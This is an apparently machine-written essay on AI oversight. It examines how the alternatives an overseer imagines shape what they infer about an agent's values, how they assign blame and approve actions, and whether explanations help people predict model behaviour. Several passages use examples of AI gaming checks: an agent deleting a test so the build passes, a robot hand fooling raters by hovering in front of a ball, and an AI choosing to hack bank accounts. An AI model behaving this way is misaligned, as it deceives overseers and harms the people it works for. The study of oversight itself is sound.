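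Neither condition is likely to hold for overseers. In the example, a careful agent would usually choose differently from the two sets, since it would rewrite the code if it could. The errors are also probably biased in one direction, because people tend to think of good options and overlook bad ones. Overseers will imagine an unavailable rewrite more often than an unavailable deletion. Imagining the rewrite makes an agent look worse than it is and imagining the deletion makes it look better, so overseers would be too harsh on average.

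This last step is a prediction from studies of imagination, and nobody has tested it on overseers.

Freedman and colleagues tested one bias that people might really have. In a fifth grid, the simulated human considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people think of a goal as the place to stop. The human therefore had to demonstrate a long route through lava. The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal, and its regret was 0.67. In the other four grids, the researchers chose the sets of routes at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Their results show which errors are dangerous but not how often people make them, and regret on a lava grid can't be converted into a measure of bad oversight.

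### Do people infer values this way?

The calculation gives the conclusion an ideal reasoner would draw from the wrong choice set. If people ignored alternatives altogether when inferring values, a wrong foil would not affect their inferences.

There is good evidence that people take account of alternatives when they infer preferences. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) asked participants to rank 47 choices made by other people by how strongly each suggested a preference for a particular item. The rankings agreed with the predictions of a model that works backwards from choices to preferences, much as Bayes' rule does above. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* cites evidence that even preschool children infer a preference when someone's selections differ from what random picking would produce.

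But people can also treat behaviour as revealing even when they know that someone had no choice. Edwards and Edwards (2022), in *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, showed 231 American adults a one-minute speech for or against legalizing medical marijuana, given by either a human or Pepper, a humanoid robot. They told some participants that the speaker had chosen the position and others that it had been assigned. Participants then rated what the speaker truly believed, from 1 (opposes legalization) to 7 (supports it).

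| Speaker | Position | Speech in favour | Speech against | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Chosen | 5.72 | 3.81 | 1.91 |
| Human | Assigned | 5.31 | 4.00 | 1.31 |
| Robot | Chosen | 5.91 | 2.62 | 3.29 |
| Robot | Assigned | 5.63 | 2.48 | 3.15 |

A speaker with an assigned position had only one option, so participants should have inferred nothing about the speaker's beliefs from the speech, and the differences in the assigned rows should have been close to zero. But assigning the position made no statistically significant difference to how much participants inferred about the speaker's beliefs. They inferred more from the robot's speech than from the human's, and were more confident in those inferences.

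Some of this may be reasonable. A robot has no obvious private opinions, so participants may have taken "what the speaker truly believes" to mean whatever someone had programmed it to say. The study also used only one robot, one human and one topic. But it suggests that an overseer could know about the agent's permissions and still take the pin as a sign of carelessness.

A difference between the two tasks could explain the conflicting results. Jern and colleagues' participants ranked dozens of choices against each other, which draws attention to how the choices differ, whereas each of Edwards and Edwards's participants watched a single speech. Overseers usually look at one action at a time, so they may be more like the second group. If so, some of their errors about a model's values would come from neglecting the alternatives rather than from imagining the wrong ones.

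#### Learning a robot's values by watching it

In the study closest to oversight, people inferred a robot's values from its behaviour. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) describes a delivery robot for which crossing mud is as bad as taking three steps. The robot takes a detour of two extra steps to avoid some mud. A person watching will probably compare this with going straight through, and conclude that the robot dislikes mud. But they don't know how much, so they may expect it to take a detour of four extra steps too. When it goes straight through instead, they learn that crossing mud is no worse for the robot than taking four steps.

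Standard methods for choosing informative demonstrations compare the robot's route with routes that differ by one initial action. Lee and colleagues argue that people don't imagine such alternatives. In one such route, the robot avoids the mud at first and then walks through it anyway, which wouldn't make sense whatever the robot valued. Their method instead estimates what the person currently believes about the robot, predicts the route they would expect, and shows them a different one.

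They tested this with 216 people, later excluding four. Participants watched five or seven demonstrations in each of three simple games and then predicted the robot's best route in new layouts. On the hardest layouts, people who had seen demonstrations chosen by the new method were right 44 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the older method. On the easiest layouts, the figures were 83 per cent for the new method and 90 for the older one. Overall there was no significant difference, and the new method took more mental effort.

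This is weak support for the fifth premise. If the alternatives people had in mind determined what they learned, we might expect a method designed around those alternatives to do better overall. But Lee and colleagues' method guessed the alternatives without asking anyone, so the guesses may have been wrong. The researchers also suspect that the first few demonstrations were too surprising to follow easily.

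### Would assuming more options help?

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err on the side of assuming a large choice set, because this makes class A2 more likely and class B3 less likely. Overseers could do the same by including anything the agent might conceivably have done in the choice set they assume.

This would help in the running example, where an overseer who adds deletion to "pin or rewrite" moves from a B3 error to a B2 error, and their probability of corner-cutting falls from 77 to 50 per cent. They no longer think badly of a careful agent, but they miss the evidence in its favour, since the correct probability is 23 per cent. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, the two classes with a larger assumed set also tended to leave the robot less confident than it should have been. An overseer who always assumes a long list of options will rarely accuse a careful agent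 of cutting corners, but may be slow to spot an agent that does.

A longer list of options can still mislead the overseer, because the formula counts each option separately. Suppose the overseer thinks of five ways to rewrite the calling code and only one way to delete the test. A careful agent rates all five rewrites highly, so the formula gives it only a 7 per cent chance of pinning, against 23 per cent for a corner-cutter. The probability of corner-cutting is then back at 77 per cent, where it started. To avoid this, the overseer should group options that are effectively the same before applying the formula.

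It would be better for the overseer to admit that they don't know which options the agent had. Suppose they know that it could pin or delete, and think there is an even chance that it could also rewrite. They can average over the two possibilities:

- A careful agent pins with probability (0.88 + 0.26) / 2 = 0.57.
- A corner-cutter pins with probability (0.27 + 0.26) / 2 ≈ 0.26.

The probability of corner-cutting is then about 32 per cent, which is much closer to the right answer than 50. The pin also raises the probability from 50 to 69 per cent that the agent couldn't rewrite the code. So an overseer who is surprised by a pin has some reason to check the permissions before drawing conclusions about the agent. Freedman and colleagues similarly suggest that robots could look for choices that seem unrealistic and check the choice set with the human.

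Averaging works only if the overseer has thought of deletion. An overseer who is unsure about the rewrite but has never considered deletion would average over "pin or rewrite" and "pin", and would still suspect the agent, at 60 per cent.

#### Options that never came up

Permissions don't fully determine which options the agent had. It could have asked for permission to edit the code, though it never did, and it is unclear whether asking should count as one of its options.

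If a careful agent values asking at 3 and a corner-cutter values it at 0, then asking has the same effect as the rewrite did above. Including it among the alternatives raises the probability of corner-cutting from 23 to 50 per cent, so an overseer who leaves it out will think the agent is probably careful, while one who includes it will think the two types are equally likely.

Suppose a shopper doesn't notice a cheap packet of peanuts on the shelf. We can't infer anything about their taste in packaging from the fact that they didn't buy it. To infer an agent's values, we should count only the options that were open to it and that it was in a position to weigh. If an agent applies a quick fix because it never thought of asking, this isn't evidence that it prefers quick fixes. But we usually can't tell whether an agent thought of asking and rejected it or never thought of it.

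### When the wrong foil gets into the feedback

Just as an overseer draws conclusions about an agent, a learning system in training draws conclusions about the overseer from their feedback, and a wrong foil can mislead it.

Jeon and colleagues discuss feedback in which a person can only reward or punish a robot. They cite studies showing that people base this feedback on how the robot's performance compares with what they expected. A punishment therefore means that the person preferred the behaviour they expected, which is the implicit foil, to the behaviour they saw.

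Suppose the overseer expected a rewrite and gives pinning the library a thumbs-down, meaning that a rewrite would have been better. In all its other runs, the agent deleted the test. A learning system that guessed the overseer's expectation from those runs would conclude that the overseer prefers deleting the test to pinning the library, which the overseer does not want it to learn.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes a way to correct for mistaken beliefs like this. In an early experiment it describes, an AI system was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. It sometimes placed the hand in front of the ball instead, and people watching the video approved because it looked like a grasp. If we knew what those people believed, we could interpret their approval as support for grasping the ball rather than for hovering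 in front of it.

Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its *features*, the aspects that matter to the person judging it. The true value of a piece of behaviour is

G = Σ λ(ω) R(ω)

where ω is a feature, λ(ω) is how strongly the feature is really present, and R(ω) is how much the person likes it. But the person can only judge what they believe happened, so their feedback is

F = Σ ε(ω) R(ω)

where ε(ω) is how strongly they believe the feature is present. If we know ε, we can use the feedback to work out R, and then use R and λ to calculate the true value.

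We can put the pinned library into this form by treating "passed up a better fix" as a feature. Suppose the overseer gives 1 point for a passing build and subtracts 2 if the agent passed up a better fix. They wrongly believe it did, so they score the pin at −1. On another task, the agent rewrites the code and gets 1 point. If we know what the overseer believed each time, we can work out both weights and see that the pin deserved 1 point too.

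If we don't know what the overseer believed, we see only that both builds passed and that the agent didn't pass up a better fix in either case, yet one scored 1 and the other −1. The obvious explanation is that the overseer dislikes pinning. An agent trained on that conclusion would learn to avoid pinning even when the only alternative is deleting the test.

#### What the correction requires

Knowing the overseer's beliefs isn't always enough to infer their values. Lang and Forré give an example in which someone judges four blocks of code, one of which has a security hole they don't notice. They never believe they are looking at a security hole, so their feedback would be the same however they felt about security holes. Adding a fifth block with a hole they do notice solves the problem, even though they still miss the first one.

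More generally, the features people believe they see must vary enough across all the examples to account for everything that could really happen. Lang and Forré call a model of someone's beliefs *complete* when it meets this condition. In the pinned library example, the overseer must therefore judge some fixes they think were the best available and others they think were not.

It also means somebody has to know what the overseer believed. Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to write this down exactly. They show that a more general model will do, provided it is complete and can represent everything that the true model of the overseer's beliefs can. To build one, they suggest using the internal representations of a capable AI model and adapting a second copy to understand things as the overseer does. This might be as simple as prompting the second copy to think like a typical human overseer,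 or using an earlier, less capable version of the model.

They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and they haven't tested it. A model told to think like a person may change what it writes without changing its internal representations to match. Their examples are also about what the AI system did, whereas foil mismatch is about what it could have done. To correct for a mismatch, the second copy would have to imagine the same alternatives as the overseer. The language models Besch and Gerstenberg tested matched people's choices of foil only some of the time.

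## How a wrong foil changes blame and approval

Suppose the old version of the library has a security hole, and an attacker uses it to break into the project's servers. The overseer wants to know whether the agent that pinned the library is to blame. This differs from asking what the agent values, since we can blame someone for a careless act without thinking them a careless person. But the answer may also depend on a foil.

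### Putting someone else in the agent's place

In *counterfactual replacement*, the foil is a different agent. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) propose that people imagine someone else in the agent's place and ask whether the outcome would have been the same. The more likely that is, the less responsible they hold the agent.

In their experiments, a village needs a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor to build a ship. One of each helps, and the village gets its ship. If the carpenter had said no, the village would have asked its other carpenters one by one. Let pᵢ be the probability that carpenter i would have said yes. The probability that at least one of them would have is

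replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

In the first experiment, 50 people rated how responsible each helper was for the ship, from 0 to 100. Only the number of possible replacements varied. The model fitted best if each replacement had a 40 per cent chance of saying yes. It then predicts a rating of about 88 for a helper with no possible replacement, 77 with one, 70 with two and 66 with three. Its predictions correlated with the average ratings at .99. Another 50 people rated gears in a machine instead of craftspeople, and the model fitted almost as well (.96), so people apply this kind of reasoning to objects too.

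The second experiment also varied how busy the replacements were. Craftspeople whose four replacements had time to spare got an average rating of 63.3, while those whose four replacements were busy got 69.5. These differences are small, and some people ignore replacements altogether. In each group of 50 in the first two experiments, the ratings of 13 to 18 participants best fitted a model based only on what each helper had contributed.

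A third experiment tested the rival theory that an agent's responsibility depends on how easily we can imagine the agent not acting, multiplied by how likely it is that the outcome would then have been different. If this were right, people should hold a very busy helper more responsible, because it is easy to imagine that helper saying no. Participants instead tended to hold busy helpers less responsible, although the difference was clear only for the gears. Participants may have assumed that busy people put in less effort. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a foil raises responsibility just because it comes easily to mind.

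All the ships got built, so the experiments tested credit rather than blame. Wu and Gerstenberg expect blame to work similarly, with people blaming an agent less for a bad outcome if someone else would have done the same.

### Who takes a machine's place?

Participants in these experiments could see every possible replacement. An overseer has to imagine one, and for an AI model it isn't obvious who or what that should be. Wu and Gerstenberg point out that a sewing machine could stand in for a tailor. In the same way, an overseer might imagine a competent person in the agent's place, a better machine, or no machine at all. The probabilities in this table are invented:

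| Imagined replacement | What would probably have happened | Chance that the old library stays | Predicted blame for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer with full permissions | A rewrite | 10% | High |
| Engineer with the agent's permissions | Another pin | 70% | Low |
| Better agent with the same permissions | A request for wider permissions, then a rewrite | 30% | Fairly high |
| Nobody | A broken build until someone fixes it | Depends on who fixes it | Unclear |

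The foils are mismatched in this case because an overseer who imagines the first engineer in place of the agent also changes the situation. Even an excellent engineer with the agent's permissions could not have rewritten the code.

*Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, by Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, provides some evidence about the last row. The researchers showed 50 people 16 simulated car journeys in which a person and an AI system shared the driving and failed to arrive on time. They expected people to hold the AI responsible partly to the extent that the journey would have succeeded without its help. Predictions on this basis correlated with people's ratings of the AI at .64. A much simpler measure, how long the AI had been driving, correlated at .96. People don't seem to have thought much about how the journey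 would have gone without the AI, though their ratings of the AI varied little between journeys.

### The same accident with a machine at the wheel

People might judge the same conduct differently in a human and a machine if they imagine different replacements for each. Researchers have tested this mostly with self-driving cars.

In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) showed 206 people in the UK six traffic incidents, each in three versions: a near miss, a minor accident and an accident with injuries. Half the participants read that an experienced human was driving, and the other half that an advanced autonomous system was. Both drivers had impeccable safety records. In five of the six scenarios, participants blamed the autonomous system more than the human when there was an accident, but not after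 a near miss.

In the sixth scenario, where passengers were getting off a bus, participants blamed the human driver more. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people expect a human to foresee that bus passengers may cross the road, but expect a machine to react faster when there is no warning.

They tested this with another 200 people and four scenarios, each with a strong or a weak warning sign. In one, a pedestrian at the edge of the pavement looks both ways and then steps out, either facing the road (a strong warning) or facing away from it and stepping backwards (a weak one). Participants tended to blame the human more when the warning was strong and the machine more when it was weak. The effect was small and the evidence for it is fairly weak (p = .032), but it fits the replacement model well. People can easily imagine another human slowing down near a bus, and another machine braking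 in a split second.

Professional judges also treat human drivers and self-driving cars differently. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, recruited 967 judges, nearly all trial judges in the United States. In their story, a taxi hits a pedestrian because a flash of light from a mirrored building fools either the driver's eyes or the car's sensors. They told the judges that self-driving and human-driven cars have similar accident rates.

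In the first of two studies, 531 judges divided the fault between the taxi and the pedestrian, who had been jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. On average, they assigned the taxi 52 per cent of the fault if it was self-driving and 43 per cent if a person was driving. The difference could decide whether the pedestrian gets any money, because she recovers nothing if she is more than half to blame. Of the judges who read about the self-driving taxi, 67 per cent put at least half the fault on it, compared with 51 per cent of those who read about a human driver.

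### The AI system that hacked bank accounts

People do not always judge machines more harshly. In Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, 50 participants read about a user who tells an AI system to make money. The user doesn't say how, and the AI system decides to hack into bank accounts. Participants rated both on scales from 0 to 100:

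| Measure | AI system | User |
|---|---|---|
| How far it caused the losses | 80 | 42 |
| Blame | 78 | 45 |
| How foreseeable the losses were to it | 68 | 38 |
| How likely the losses would have been without it | 16 | 38 |

The AI system scored worse on all four measures, including the last, where a low number means its involvement made more difference. But the two had acted very differently, since only the AI system had chosen to break the law.

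Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles for a new group of participants so that they could compare a person and an AI system in the same position. An AI system told a person to make money, and the person decided to hack bank accounts. Participants gave this person an average of 94 for blame, compared with 74 for an AI system that had made the same choice. The gap was wider when the instruction was explicitly to hack the accounts, with 87 for a person who obeyed and 47 for an AI system that did.

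Carro and Lagnado think this is because people see humans as more autonomous. In terms of foils, this could mean that people easily imagine a person refusing a computer's order to rob a bank, but perhaps find it harder to imagine software refusing its user.

However, the researchers asked participants how likely the losses would have been without each party, but didn't ask about refusal. The answers were nearly the same for the obedient AI system (22) and the obedient person (23), so the foil in which the agent is absent can't explain the 40-point difference in blame. Some other foil might, or the difference might have nothing to do with foils.

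In another study, *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado asked 298 people about a patient who harms herself a few hours after talking to a therapist. The therapist was either a human or an AI, and showed high, medium or low empathy. Participants' ratings of the human and the AI did not differ significantly at any level of empathy, either for blame or for how far the therapist had caused the outcome. When empathy was medium or low, however, participants thought the human was better placed to foresee the harm.

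With about 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference. Participants also explained their ratings in their own words. They mentioned alternatives to what had happened in 13 per cent of explanations when the therapist showed high empathy, 31 per cent when it showed medium empathy and 34 per cent when it showed low empathy. As norm theory would predict, people seem to think more about alternatives when someone falls short of their expectations.

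### Is the foil responsible?

In these studies, people sometimes judged humans and machines differently for doing the same thing. The studies don't establish that different foils caused this, because none of them measured which alternative each participant had in mind or varied it independently of whether the driver or therapist was a human or a machine. The difference in judgments could have several other causes.

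Two results suggest that dislike or distrust of machines, though the simplest explanation, does not fully explain how people assign blame. Zhang and colleagues asked participants beforehand how much they trusted self-driving cars and how likely they were to use one, and the answers had almost no correlation with blame (between −.05 and .13). *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) did find a link, but trust in self-driving cars explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in blame.

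Rachlinski and Wistrich's second study is harder to explain without some kind of bias. They told 436 judges that the taxi company had accepted full liability, and asked only how much it should pay for the pedestrian's pain and suffering. That amount shouldn't depend on what else the driver could have done. Yet the average award was $330,000 if the taxi was self-driving and $256,000 if a person was driving. The median was $100,000 in both cases, so the difference was mostly at the extremes: 6 per cent of judges awarded nothing against the self-driving taxi, compared with 13 per cent against the human-driven one. The judges may have been punishing the company for what they saw as a worse fault, or assuming that a self-driving taxi would hit someone harder because it wouldn't brake at the last moment.

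Another possible explanation is people's beliefs about capability. Zhang and colleagues favour it, but Franklin and colleagues' results count against it. Across two studies with 198 and 317 participants, people blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for the same mistakes. In the second study, participants also thought machines were more likely to make a mistake in those situations, and that the situations were harder for them. If people blamed machines only because they expected more of them, they should have thought machines less likely to make a mistake and the situations easier for them. But participants gave their expectations after reading about several crashes, which may have lowered their opinion of machines.

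Capability beliefs might also affect blame by changing the foil. If I think a machine could have braked in time, braking in time becomes the alternative I compare the crash with. So evidence that capability beliefs affect blame is consistent with an effect of foils but doesn't establish one.

To isolate the foil's effect, researchers would need to change only the alternative that people consider. For example, everyone could read the same account of the pinned library, the permissions involved and the later break-in, except that half would read that an AI agent had pinned it and half that an engineer had. Within each half, one group would compare the pin with rewriting the code, another would compare it with deleting the test, and a third would get no comparison. Everyone would then rate how much blame the agent or engineer deserved.

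If foils matter, people who think about the rewrite should assign more blame than people who think about deletion. If different foils also explain why people judge humans and machines differently, any gap in the third group should shrink when people consider the same foil for both. If the gap stayed the same size, that would suggest dislike of machines or something similar.

In this version, researchers tell all participants that the rewrite was impossible, so it tests whether a foil can influence people even when they have reason to reject it. To study overseers who don't know about the permissions, researchers could withhold that information until after the first rating, then reveal it and ask for a second rating.

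Two existing experiments come close to testing this, but both changed what the alternative would have led to, rather than which alternative people had in mind. One is the study of the runner and her painkiller. In the other, Tsirtsis and colleagues used pairs of car journeys with identical driving and decisions, which differed only in whether the person's other choice, letting the AI drive or not, would have got them there on time. When it would have, participants held the person about 6.5 points more responsible out of 100, but the plausible range (−0.8 to 13.8) includes zero.

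### Foils that explain and foils that set a standard

Even if a foil changes the verdict, the verdict may not be wrong. An overseer who blames the agent for not asking permission to edit the code can admit that the agent never thought of asking, and blame it for that instead. If the overseer is right, it would be a mistake to correct the foil to match the options the agent weighed, because that would excuse the agent for its own lack of thought.

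This is a good reply, but it works only for some foils. Overseers use an *explanatory foil* to find out why the agent did what it did, and a *standard-setting foil* to specify what the agent should have done.

The law makes a related distinction. Wu and Gerstenberg write that jurors in a negligence case may have to consider what a "reasonable person" would have done in the defendant's situation, and also have to decide whether the harm would have happened "but for" what the defendant did. The first question sets a standard, and defendants can't escape it by saying they never thought of the careful option. The second is about what caused the harm rather than why the defendant acted, so it isn't quite the same as an explanatory foil.

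The pinned library has one foil that was closed to the agent and one that was open but ignored:

| Foil | "It pinned the library instead because it prefers quick fixes" | "It should have done this instead" |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the code (closed) | Wrong, because it lacked permission | Unfair to the agent |
| Ask for permission (open but ignored) | Unsupported, because nothing suggests that it weighed asking | Can be fair |

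Any blame for the missing rewrite belongs with whoever set the permissions, but redirecting it may be hard. When Carro and Lagnado added to their story a developer who had released the AI system despite a known danger, or without testing it, participants blamed the user less but hardly changed their view of the AI system. That developer had not restricted the AI system's options, however, so people might react differently to one who had.

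An overseer whose foil is that the agent asks for permission makes a mistake only if they infer "it chose not to ask" from "it should have asked". That the agent should have asked is a reason to tell it to ask next time. Saying it chose not to ask suggests that it avoids supervision, which would be much more worrying and which the overseer has no evidence for.

A measure of how far foils and alternatives overlap will overstate the number of mistaken verdicts. In the invented survey of overseers, 22 of the 36 who had a foil were thinking of the rewrite and 8 of asking first. The agent acted on neither foil, but only the 22 would be unfair to blame it for falling short of theirs.

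It is not always fair to judge an agent against an option just because the option was open to it. If the agent was working overnight and nobody could have answered until morning, a reasonable engineer might have pinned the library and left a note. The agent might also have been at fault for not asking without being responsible for the break-in. If the overseer would have told it to pin the library anyway, the attacker would still have got in, and asking would have made no difference.

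It is also unclear whether the standard should come from people or machines. UK law counts a product as defective if it is less safe than "persons generally are entitled to expect", and Zhang and colleagues note that this test relies heavily on experience and intuition. If people wrongly believe that a machine could have prevented an accident, they may hold it to a standard that no machine could meet, which would be as unfair as blaming the agent for not rewriting code it couldn't edit.

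A higher standard for machines can be reasonable. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that a moment's inattention may be more forgivable in a human driver than a similar failure in a self-driving car, because the car's failure may come from engineers who didn't test it properly. They think bias explains their results, but acknowledge that the judges in their study may have been right to expect more of the self-driving car.

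### Approving the next action

An overseer deciding whether to approve an action can't defend a wrong foil this way. They can be wrong about what will happen if they say no, whatever the agent ought to do.

Suppose the agent asks before it pins the library, and a rewrite is worth 3 to the overseer, a pin 2 and a deleted test 0. If the overseer refuses, the agent will either rewrite the code, with probability q, or delete the test, so refusing is worth 3q on average. Approving the pin is worth 2, so the overseer should refuse only if q is above two thirds. An overseer who doesn't know about the permissions might put q at 0.9 and refuse, expecting to gain 0.7. But q is actually 0, so refusing leaves them 2 worse off.

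The overseer can also approve too easily. If they think the only alternative to the pin is deleting the test, they will gladly accept the pin, when they could have allowed the agent to edit the code and got a rewrite instead.

Approval may also depend less on foils than blame does. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how far they would trust the driver to operate safely in future, a judgment closer to approval than to blame. For self-driving cars, the answers correlated strongly with how much participants had trusted the technology before reading about any accidents (.58 to .62), but the correlation with earlier trust was much weaker for human drivers (.12 to .29). If overseers of AI agents are similar, learning what an agent's options really were might persuade them that it did nothing wrong without making them more willing to approve what it does next.

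## Whether explanations help people predict what a model will do

An overseer might ask a coding agent to explain its last action before approving the next one. If the agent replies that it pinned a library's version because it couldn't edit the calling code, the overseer can expect it to rewrite that code once it has permission. Researchers have tested whether explanations help people make such predictions, mostly on tasks simpler than coding.

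### Predicting with and without an explanation

A model is *simulatable* if people can predict its outputs on new inputs. In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed two ways to test this. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and an explanation, and predicts the output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, and works out how a change to the input would affect the output. An explanation's *counterfactual simulatability* is how well it lets someone predict the model's output on changed inputs, which are counterfactuals but not foils.

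People can often guess a model's output without help, so accurate predictions don't prove that an explanation was useful. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore had people predict the same outputs twice, first without explanations and then with them:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

In one item from the study, a small neural network had classed the film review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. Participants had to predict how it would class "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." Without explanations, 3 of 6 predictions were right. Some participants then saw an explanation from LIME, a method that estimates how much each word pushed the output toward positive or negative. LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a negative one. The changed review keeps both positive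 words and replaces "sucks" with a similar word, "bothers", so the output should still be positive, and it was. Participants who saw this explanation or one other kind predicted again, and 5 of 6 predictions were right.

Explanations failed on another item, where "A bittersweet film" became "A teary film" and other words changed too. One explanation gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for the positive output, so it gave no guidance about the changed review, which lacked that word. After seeing explanations, people got only 7 of 13 predictions right.

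### Explanations from algorithms and from language models

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates, who made more than 2,100 predictions of how models would classify film reviews and whether models would label people in census records as earning over $50,000 a year. Without explanations, average accuracy was about 70 per cent in forward simulation and 63 per cent in counterfactual simulation.

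| Method | What it shows | Gain in forward simulation (points) | Gain in counterfactual simulation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights for words or facts | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | A rule under which the output rarely changes | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | A similar example | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Decision boundary | A series of edits that flips the output | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | All four together | −2.1 | 7.4 |

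Of these ten gains, only the prototype method's gain of 9.5 points was statistically significant. Splitting the results by type of data instead showed a significant gain of 11 points for LIME on the census records. That makes two significant results in 20 comparisons, and we would expect about one by chance even if no explanation helped.

Participants also rated how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. These ratings did not reliably predict whether participants correctly predicted the system's output for the changed input. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 on the 7-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

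Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied counterfactual simulation to explanations that language models write about their own answers. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The researchers measured an explanation's *precision*:

precision = correct predictions / changed questions whose answer the explanation implies

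Researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 yes/no questions that required combining several facts. People then used the models' explanations to predict their answers to related questions. On average, about 80 per cent of these predictions were correct. In one case, GPT-4 said that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly was hard to get there too, but it didn't.

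An overseer can't tell from how convincing an explanation is whether it will support good predictions. Chen and colleagues had people rate explanations for factual accuracy and logic, and these ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.01). Disagreement between raters can't account for this, since their ratings correlated with each other at 0.39.

The 80 per cent figure doesn't measure how much the explanations helped, because nobody made predictions without them. But the explanations did affect what people predicted. When the researchers made a model defend an answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent.

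### Twenty-eight people predicting GPT-4

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used the two-phase design with the same kind of yes/no question. Their 28 volunteers were all students, and most used language models often. In each trial, participants saw a starter question, the answer from a "robot" (GPT-4) and a follow-up question. They predicted the robot's answer to the follow-up, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote down their reasoning. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its answer to the starter question.

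With explanations, participants' average confidence rose sharply, from 3.21 to 4.38, but their accuracy rose only slightly, from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.

Even the small gain in accuracy is uncertain. There were 100 questions of each of seven types, and the paper reports no significance test. If we treat the 700 predictions in each phase as independent, the gain could plausibly be anywhere from about −3 to +7 points. Matching the predictions across phases would probably narrow this range, but we would need to know how many changed.

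Some of the extra confidence may not have come from the explanations either. Participants always saw them in the second phase, after some practice, and no comparison group did both phases without them. The instructions also described each explanation as the robot's reasoning for the *follow-up* question, when it was about the starter question. This could have made the explanations seem more relevant than they were.

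The results depended heavily on how the researchers had built the follow-up questions:

| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Reverses a background assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Adds relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
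| Makes a word stronger or weaker, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |

In Hong and Roth's study, explanations improved people's predictions by 6 points on questions with added facts but made them slightly worse on questions written by GPT-3.5. People did worse than guessing when a question reversed an assumption, for example by asking about Mount Fuji if the sea were 4,000 metres higher, and explanations only partly fixed this.

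#### Where the explanations went wrong

The participants' notes help explain the small gain. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also answered the follow-up question. They added little when the follow-up was so similar to the starter question that people already expected the same answer.

Sometimes the explanation didn't address the condition that had changed. In explaining its answer about whether a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800, GPT-4 used the words "if all conditions align". The follow-up question changed a condition, and the participant couldn't tell whether GPT-4 would still say the purchase was possible. An overseer in the pinned-library example would have the same trouble predicting what the agent would do with wider permissions if its explanation covered only protecting the test suite.

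Other explanations persuaded people with plausible details that didn't determine the model's answer. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the robot would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of how such details can lead someone to abandon a correct prediction. Errors like this could help explain why confidence rose so much more than accuracy.

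*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) tested a different kind of transparency. Participants wrote instructions for emotional-support chatbots and misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse, such as how flattering or empathetic the chatbot would be. Some participants saw a chart that predicted these traits from the model's activations. The chart also increased their trust, but it did not change how they revised their designs. However, the researchers measured accuracy against the model's activations rather than the chatbots' later behaviour.

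#### Why language models seemed to benefit more

Hong and Roth repeated the test with two language models as the predictors. Explanations raised accuracy by about 31 points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger, compared with 2 for people.

But the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas people had to answer every question. With GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning as the explanation, the weaker model's prediction accuracy on the questions that GPT-4 wrote rose from 48 to 81 per cent, mainly because it attempted 91 per cent of the questions rather than 57. On the questions it attempted, accuracy rose only from 84 to 88 per cent. On the questions that people had also answered, the language model's predictions agreed with theirs only about 60 per cent of the time. We should therefore be careful about using models' predictions to estimate how much an explanation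 would help an overseer.

### When models make the predictions

Most recent studies use language models as predictors because they can make thousands of predictions cheaply. The results for self-explanations are better in some settings than in others.

#### The positive case

The best evidence that explanations help comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on seven datasets. The models made binary decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. Five other language models, rather than people, then predicted what each model would decide in a similar case, with and without seeing its explanation.

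The changed inputs were real records that differed from the original in at most two respects. The researchers argue that random edits often produce incoherent cases, and that changing one factor at a time can't show how factors interact.

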